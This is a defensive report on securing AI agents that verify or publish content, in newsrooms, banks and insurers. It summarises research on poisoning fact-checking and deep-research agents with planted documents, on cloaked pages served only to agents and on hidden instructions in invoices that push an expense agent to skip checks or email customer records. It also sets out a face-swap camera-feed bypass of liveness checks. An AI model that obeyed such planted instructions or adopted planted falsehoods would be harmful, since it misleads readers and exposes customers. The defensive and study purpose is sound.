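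### Agents that publish without a person

The European Commission's guidelines address AI agents, but the EU code has no measure specifically for them. Neither NIST's report nor the agencies' guidance on Content Credentials sets rules for an agent that publishes by itself.

An agent that deals with people has to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the picture desk's agent emails a witness to ask about the flood, the email should identify the sender as an AI acting for the newspaper. If the provider can't predict whether an agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

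Text, images, audio and video that an agent produces for people need marks like any other AI output, but its intermediate reasoning, its web requests and messages that only other agents read do not. This is sensible for routine traffic, but it lets one agent pass an AI-written summary to another with nothing to show where it came from. The marking duty doesn't help if the second agent stores the summary and later treats it as a source. To prevent this, an organisation has to keep its own record of where stored material came from, as OWASP's memory playbook recommends.

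The strictest rules concern published text. If the newspaper lets its agent post short reports on floods, each report needs a label unless a person with relevant knowledge has examined its substance, including the facts, and someone holds editorial responsibility. Review by a second AI doesn't count as human review, even if an editor then corrects the grammar. The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. Deepfake images, audio and video need a label even after editorial review.

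These rules require disclosure but still allow an agent to publish without human review. A false flood report with a clear AI label could satisfy Article 50, whereas an approval checkpoint would hold the report until a person had checked it.

It may also be hard to prove that a review took place. Under the code, organisations without established editorial procedures should describe how they review text and who is responsible, but the code explicitly doesn't require a record for each article. If an agent drafts 300 reports a day and the publisher attaches no labels, a regulator would want to know which of them a person had read. The regulator could check this with a log of the reviewer, the time and the exact version approved, and could also use it to detect later changes by the agent.

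## Applying the controls to a workflow that verifies content

A news desk can use provenance marks and detectors as clues, but somebody still has to reach a verdict. Suppose a stranger sends a newspaper a 40-second video of an explosion at a fuel depot, allegedly filmed that morning. The desk's agent receives the file, reads its provenance data, searches for earlier copies and retrieves reports of the event. It then asks a second agent to review its findings and sends an editor a verdict of "genuine", "false" or "unconfirmed".

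The video may be AI-generated, or it may show a real explosion that happened in another country three years ago. The sender may also have published false reports for the agent to find.

### The six steps

Most of the controls in this table come from OWASP's playbooks. None of OWASP's worked examples is about verifying news, so the matches are a matter of judgement.

| Step | Threat | Prescribed control | What the control leaves open |
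|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the file | Text in the video or its caption tells the agent to call it genuine (T6) | Isolate the software that opens the file; don't let the agent publish | A fake that contains no instructions |
| Read its provenance | A forged or revoked credential | Check the signature, the issuer and revocation | Most files have no credential, and a valid one doesn't confirm the caption |
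| Search for earlier copies | A compromised search tool (T17), or requests that use up its quota (T4) | Approved tools; limits on requests | An old video that the search service never indexed or fails to recognise |
| Retrieve reports | False reports mislead the agent, which may store them (T1) or build on them (T5) | Several sources; a record of where each stored fact came from | Several reports with the same false origin |
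| Ask the second agent | Someone impersonates an agent (T9) or alters its messages (T12) | Mutual authentication; protected messages; agreement between agents | A genuine agent that passes on a falsehood |
| Send the verdict | The editor trusts a wrong answer (T15) or has too many to read (T10) | Approval before publication; short explanations; limits on the queue | A convincing summary of false evidence |

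Poor records (T8) are a threat at every step, and signed logs are the prescribed control for it.

These controls are strongest against attacks that require tampering, such as altering a message between the agents. Most of the gaps in the last column involve no tampering. For example, a forger can publish a false report on their own website without breaking into anything the newspaper controls.

### When every control works and the verdict is wrong

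The forger might set up two websites that look like local news outlets, both reporting the explosion and quoting the same invented fire officer. The desk's agent finds them with an approved search tool, concludes that the video is genuine and sends a signed message to the second agent. The second agent verifies the signature, opens the same two websites and agrees. The editor receives a false verdict even though the log records each step accurately.

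Every control in this example worked as intended. The signature established which agent sent the message, and the permissions kept both agents within their roles, but neither control tests whether the fire officer exists. The desk can later search the log for other verdicts that relied on the same two websites.

OWASP's closest guidance is its advice on cascading hallucinations (T5), which recommends validating information against several sources and rechecking AI-generated knowledge before using it in critical decisions. The advice mainly concerns falsehoods that a model produces, but it applies equally well to falsehoods that a model takes from its sources and treats as true.

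OWASP also admits that this validation is as hard to scale as human review. If 40 videos arrive each day and a careful second check takes 15 minutes, checking them all takes ten hours of work a day. OWASP suggests the same remedy as for overloaded reviewers, so a newspaper might reserve the full check for videos the editor wants to publish. Having more agents do the checking would save even more time, but only works if the agents make different mistakes.

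### Why independence matters

Suppose three checkers each reach the wrong verdict 10% of the time, independently of each other, and the desk accepts the majority's answer. The majority is wrong if exactly two checkers err or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that in 5% of cases all three rely on the same forged source and it misleads all of them. In the other 95%, they err independently as before:

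0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.077

The majority is now wrong in 7.7% of cases, so the shared source removes most of the benefit of having three checkers. The table shows the same calculation for other arrangements. Where all the checkers must agree, any disagreement goes to a person.

| Arrangement | Wrong verdicts accepted | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent checkers, majority decides | 2.8% | None |
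| Three checkers, shared forged source in 5% of cases, majority decides | 7.7% | None |
| Five checkers, same shared source, majority decides | 5.8% | None |
| Three checkers, same shared source, all must agree | 5.1% | 26% |
| Three checkers, the source misleads only two, all must agree | 0.6% | 30% |

Adding checkers can't bring the error rate below 5%, because the forged source misleads them all. Requiring them all to agree doesn't solve this either. The large improvement comes from giving one checker evidence the forger hasn't touched and the power to block the verdict. People then have to settle 30% of cases, or 12 of the desk's 40 daily videos.

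These percentages are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that errors are independent in the other 95% of cases, because agents from different suppliers may make the same mistakes, as CAISI's competition suggested.

Sources that look separate may not be independent. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examines agents that search the web and write long reports. For many kinds of questions, including ones about money, medicine and products, these agents often rely on a surprisingly small number of pages written by ordinary users, such as forum posts. The problem could be worse for breaking news, which wasn't among those examples, because the first reports of an explosion may all repeat one person's post.

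### Fact-checking agents given planted evidence

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted evidence could reverse the verdicts of two fact-checking agents, DEFAME and InFact. Both agents break a claim into smaller questions and look for evidence on each. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have assessed. The researchers tested each agent only on claims it had already judged correctly, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact.

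Each claim came with a collection of web evidence, averaging 823 items. The researchers added false items of up to 30 words each, equal to 1% of the collection, or about eight for an average claim. This reversed 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46.0% of InFact's. If verdicts such as "not enough evidence" also count as failures, the figures rise to 55.8% and 65.3%.

Planting instructions was much less effective. Added items that told the agents which verdict to give reversed only 19.3% of DEFAME's verdicts and 16.1% of InFact's. Items that simply asserted the false answer reversed almost as many, at 17.8% and 14.6%. A news desk that filters out hidden instructions but accepts everything else it retrieves would miss the more effective attack.

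Breaking a claim into questions gives some protection, particularly when one question is about where the claim came from. He et al. use the example of a letter in which Sean Connery supposedly refused to appear in an Apple advertisement. Planted evidence might state that Connery's friends confirm the story. But an agent that asks who first published the letter finds Scoopertino, a satirical website, and can reject the claim even if some of its other answers are wrong. The attack did better than earlier ones because it targeted the separate questions as well as the main claim.

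The attack also exploited the agents' published explanations, which reveal the evidence behind each verdict. Against InFact, using these explanations to decide where to concentrate the false evidence raised the success rate from 33.6% to 46.0%. Newspapers can still share their reasoning with readers. The attacker needs to see the explanation before planting the evidence, so a desk can keep its agent private while it checks a video and explain the verdict when it publishes.

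The researchers tested three defences using the same small amount of planted evidence:

- Rewording the claim before checking it lowered the success rate to 39.4% for both agents.
- Removing groups of unusually similar evidence lowered it to 26.0% for DEFAME and 26.6% for InFact.
- Looking for unnatural wording offered little protection, because the false items read much like the genuine ones.

Removing similar evidence was the best of the three, but it could cause problems with breaking news. Dozens of honest outlets may publish nearly the same agency report, and the filter could wrongly treat them as a planted group.

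The main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the exact percentages don't carry over to current agents. The researchers also put the false items directly into the evidence collections, whereas a real forger would have to get a search engine to find them.

### Research agents given one false document

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. The researchers gave 100 research questions to two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. For each question, an AI model made up a false conclusion and wrote documents that supported it but contained no instructions. The researchers checked by hand that every conclusion was false, then added some of the documents to the material the agents could retrieve. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion.

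Without a planted document, no report did so. With one, 54.7% did on average. Three documents raised the figure to 61.0%, and five brought it to 58.3%, so additional copies made little difference. The documents' position in the search results hardly mattered either, but these two factors did:

- Timing: agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of cases when the document was there from the start, 44.2% when it arrived during the research and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report.
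- Style: documents that looked like research papers misled the agents in 61.0% of cases, compared with 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts.

The timing result is especially relevant to news because evidence about an explosion may arrive minutes before publication, when an agent has little chance to find anything that contradicts it. The desk could require a new round of searches whenever late evidence would change the verdict. Zhu and colleagues didn't test that rule, but it follows from the much lower adoption rates when agents still had research to do.

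The researchers kept a document only if five models with web search had all classified it as misleading, including the three models that later ran the research agents. A model could therefore reject a document when asked to check it, yet accept the same conclusion in the middle of a longer task. A news desk should check important sources as a separate task.

The study also tested a second agent as a checker, much like the one in the news desk's workflow. The researchers ran these tests on DeerFlow. Without any defence, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of cases, depending on the model.

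| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instructions to verify evidence before relying on it | 37–57% |
| A second agent that checks the finished report claim by claim | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The second agent helped a lot with one model and much less with another. It ran on the same model as the first agent and searched the same material, including the planted documents, so it wasn't an independent check. With one of the three models, combining the defences did worse (62%) than using either alone (57% and 58%). The study didn't test a checker with separate evidence, which would be the most useful comparison for a newsroom.

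Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of cases with one document and 54% with three. The researchers had to supply the documents as files rather than search results, so the product may have given them more weight than it would give an unknown website.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, summarises two experiments. In SafeSearch, researchers inserted one unreliable AI-written website into real search results across 300 test cases. The most vulnerable agent failed in 90.5% of cases, and falsehoods that were hard to verify did the most damage. Breadcrumbing found that agents often dilute the effect of a single false page by cross-checking it. The attack became much more effective when every search returned one page from the same coordinated false story.

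The studies disagree somewhat on whether a single false document is enough to mislead an agent. The answer probably depends on the agent and on whether its later searches find something true. A newsroom should prepare for several coordinated false sources, because a forger who can create one convincing website can easily create more.

### Making the second check independent

The news desk can start by tracing each report of the explosion to its origin. If five websites quote the same fire officer, they count as one source, and that source is unconfirmed until somebody verifies that the officer exists. The agent can do much of this work by listing who reportedly saw the explosion and which reports repeat someone else's account.

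At least one check should use evidence the forger is unlikely to control. A reporter could call the fire service on a number the newspaper already has, or compare the buildings in the video with older pictures of the depot. These checks can also fail, but for different reasons than a web search does. A press officer may not have heard about the explosion yet, or a forger may have used real footage of the right depot from an earlier fire.

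The editor also needs to see what the agent saw. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents*, attackers can recognise page requests from research agents and show false content only to them. An editor who later clicks the link in the agent's report sees a harmless page. The desk should save an exact copy of every page the agent relies on and compare the important ones with what an ordinary browser shows. A difference could have an innocent cause, such as an update to the page, but is a good reason to hold the verdict.

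Finally, "unconfirmed" has to be an acceptable answer. If the desk judges its agent by how many videos it settles, it encourages the agent's developers to turn weak evidence into firm verdicts. For the explosion, the newspaper can report that a video is circulating and that it has not confirmed where or when it was filmed, or leave the video out until it knows more.

### Remote identity checks

When a customer opens a bank account online, they photograph an identity document and record a short video of their face, and software checks whether the two faces match. The software usually also performs a liveness check, which looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) warns that such checks create more openings for attackers when they are fully automated or unsupervised.

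MITRE's catalogue includes a case study in which researchers got past a check of this kind. They collected a victim's personal details and photographs and used face-swapping software to produce a live video with the victim's face. They replaced the phone's camera feed with that video, and a financial services app accepted them as the victim despite its liveness check. iProov (2025), which sells identity checks, states that its own security testers demonstrated the attack. The case shows that the attack can work, but not how often criminals succeed with it.

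In a second case, which MITRE attributes to a criminal, the ProKYC tool was used to make a false identity document and a video of the same invented face. The document and the video matched because one person had made both, so, as with the two false news websites, the match was no evidence that either was genuine. The bank would need evidence from outside the application, such as the issuing authority's records or the signed data on a passport's chip.

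In a biometric data injection attack, an attacker replaces a camera feed with false video. This differs from prompt injection because the video contains no instructions. It also differs from a presentation attack, in which someone holds a photograph or wears a mask in front of a real camera. A bank that tests only for masks and photographs could miss a replaced feed.

The main European specification for this problem is CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), published by the standards body CEN. It defines an injection attack as replacing the captured sample before the system extracts the features it will compare. It distinguishes two types of defence. One looks for the method of attack, such as a fake camera, and the other looks for signs that the face itself is false. The distinction is useful because a better deepfake may get past the second type but still depend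 on a fake camera that the first can detect.

The specification also sets out how to test products. Evaluators try attacks of varying difficulty and rate each by factors such as the time, expertise, equipment and product knowledge it requires. They also test whether the product accepts legitimate users, because a product could block every attack by rejecting everyone.

A good test result doesn't rule out every threat. The CEN specification excludes the evaluation of cryptographic protections and the testing of masks and other presentation attacks, which a separate ISO/IEC standard covers. It is also about biometric data, so a bank needs other checks for forged documents. In the ProKYC case, a system could correctly match a face to a document and still accept a person who doesn't exist.

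CEN approved the specification in October 2024 for an initial three years, and it is not yet a full European Standard. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* describes it as the only formal technical specification in use for this purpose. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard, builds on the European specification. The testing company iBeta began offering tests against the European specification in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), which gives 2027 as the expected date for the international standard.

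iProov urges companies to prefer suppliers that have passed the European tests, as InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (2025) reports. iProov may benefit from that advice, but the advice is sound as long as buyers also ask which version of the product the laboratory tested, at what level and when. Signed camera data would be a stronger protection in principle. The experts whom Biometric Update cites don't expect it to become mandatory soon, because many consumer cameras have no such protection.

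Banks have an advantage over the news desk because they usually provide the app that records the video, so they can look for a fake camera while the customer is using it. The news desk receives a finished file and can't inspect the phone that supposedly filmed the explosion. Banks with branches can also invite an applicant they have doubts about to come in.

Splitting the work between agents could weaken these checks. OWASP describes a fraudster who exploits inconsistencies between agents that each perform part of an identity check. Each agent approves its part of an application that would fail if it were examined as a whole. For example, one agent might accept the document and another the face, while neither notices that the applicant's phone was used to open six accounts under different names. The bank needs a final check that combines all the results.

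### Which controls carry over to insurance claims

An insurer's agent might receive a photograph of a damaged car, a repair invoice and a statement from the driver. OWASP's closest worked example is an agent that processes employees' expense claims. Hidden instructions in a submitted document make the agent prioritize speed over verification, so it approves large payments without checking them. In a variant, the attacker uses an invoice to make the agent email them customer records.

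The access controls carry over to insurance almost unchanged. The agent that reads claims shouldn't be able to pay them, and ordinary software should enforce the policy's limits. Signed logs, saved copies of the evidence and human approval of large payments are as useful to an insurer as to a newspaper.

Corroboration is harder for the insurer, because a scratch in a car park may have no witnesses, whereas an explosion at a fuel depot should have many. The claimant supplies the photograph, the invoice and the statement, so three consistent documents may amount to a single source. The insurer can get separate evidence by inspecting the car or calling the garage on a number it found independently. It can also search its own records for the same photograph in an earlier claim. It usually has days to do this, while the news desk may have minutes.

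Insurers need to take more care with memory than news desks do, because agents that learn from past claims are open to slow attacks. Insurers should let the agent learn only from claims whose outcome somebody has confirmed.

The consequences of a wrong "false" verdict also change. A newspaper that rejects a genuine video may lose a story, but an insurer that rejects a genuine photograph may leave an honest customer without the money for repairs. When fakes are rare, most detector flags can be wrong, so a flag should lead to an inspection and never to an automatic refusal.

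### An order for a small team

OWASP arranges its playbooks to match its list of threats, so their numbers don't indicate what to do first. A news desk with two editors and one part-time developer could adopt the controls in this order, starting with those that are cheap and work regardless of what caused an error:

1. Remove the agent's ability to publish or change records. The agent recommends and an editor decides. This takes little programming, and it limits the damage from hidden instructions, planted reports and honest mistakes alike.
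2. Save the evidence. For each verdict, the software should keep the original file, exact copies of the pages the agent used, the times and the editor's decision, in a place the agent can't alter. Without these records, the team can't investigate a mistake or find other verdicts that share its cause.
3. Write a rule for "genuine". The rule could require at least one piece of evidence with a separate origin, which a person has checked. This costs staff time, so it should apply only to videos the newspaper wants to publish. It comes third because it is the first control on the list that directly addresses a false report from a properly working agent.
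4. Turn off long-term memory. A false fact in one session can spoil one verdict, but a stored one can spoil many. The team can turn memory back on once each entry has a recorded source.
5. Add the quick checks. Reading credentials, trying watermark checkers and searching for earlier copies take little time and can expose an old or openly AI-made video. They come after the rule on sources so that nobody treats a clean result as confirmation.
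6. Test the whole process, including the editor. The developer can add false reports to a closed test collection, without putting anything on the public web, and count how many reach an approved verdict. Small tests need cautious reading. Even if the desk catches all 20 false stories in a test, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.
7. Consider a second agent. Authentication between agents, and OWASP's scores for how far to trust each one, become necessary only at this stage. Zhu and colleagues' results are a good reason to wait, because a second agent that reads the same false evidence may add little. The team should give it different sources and keep it only if repeated tests show that it catches errors the editor misses.
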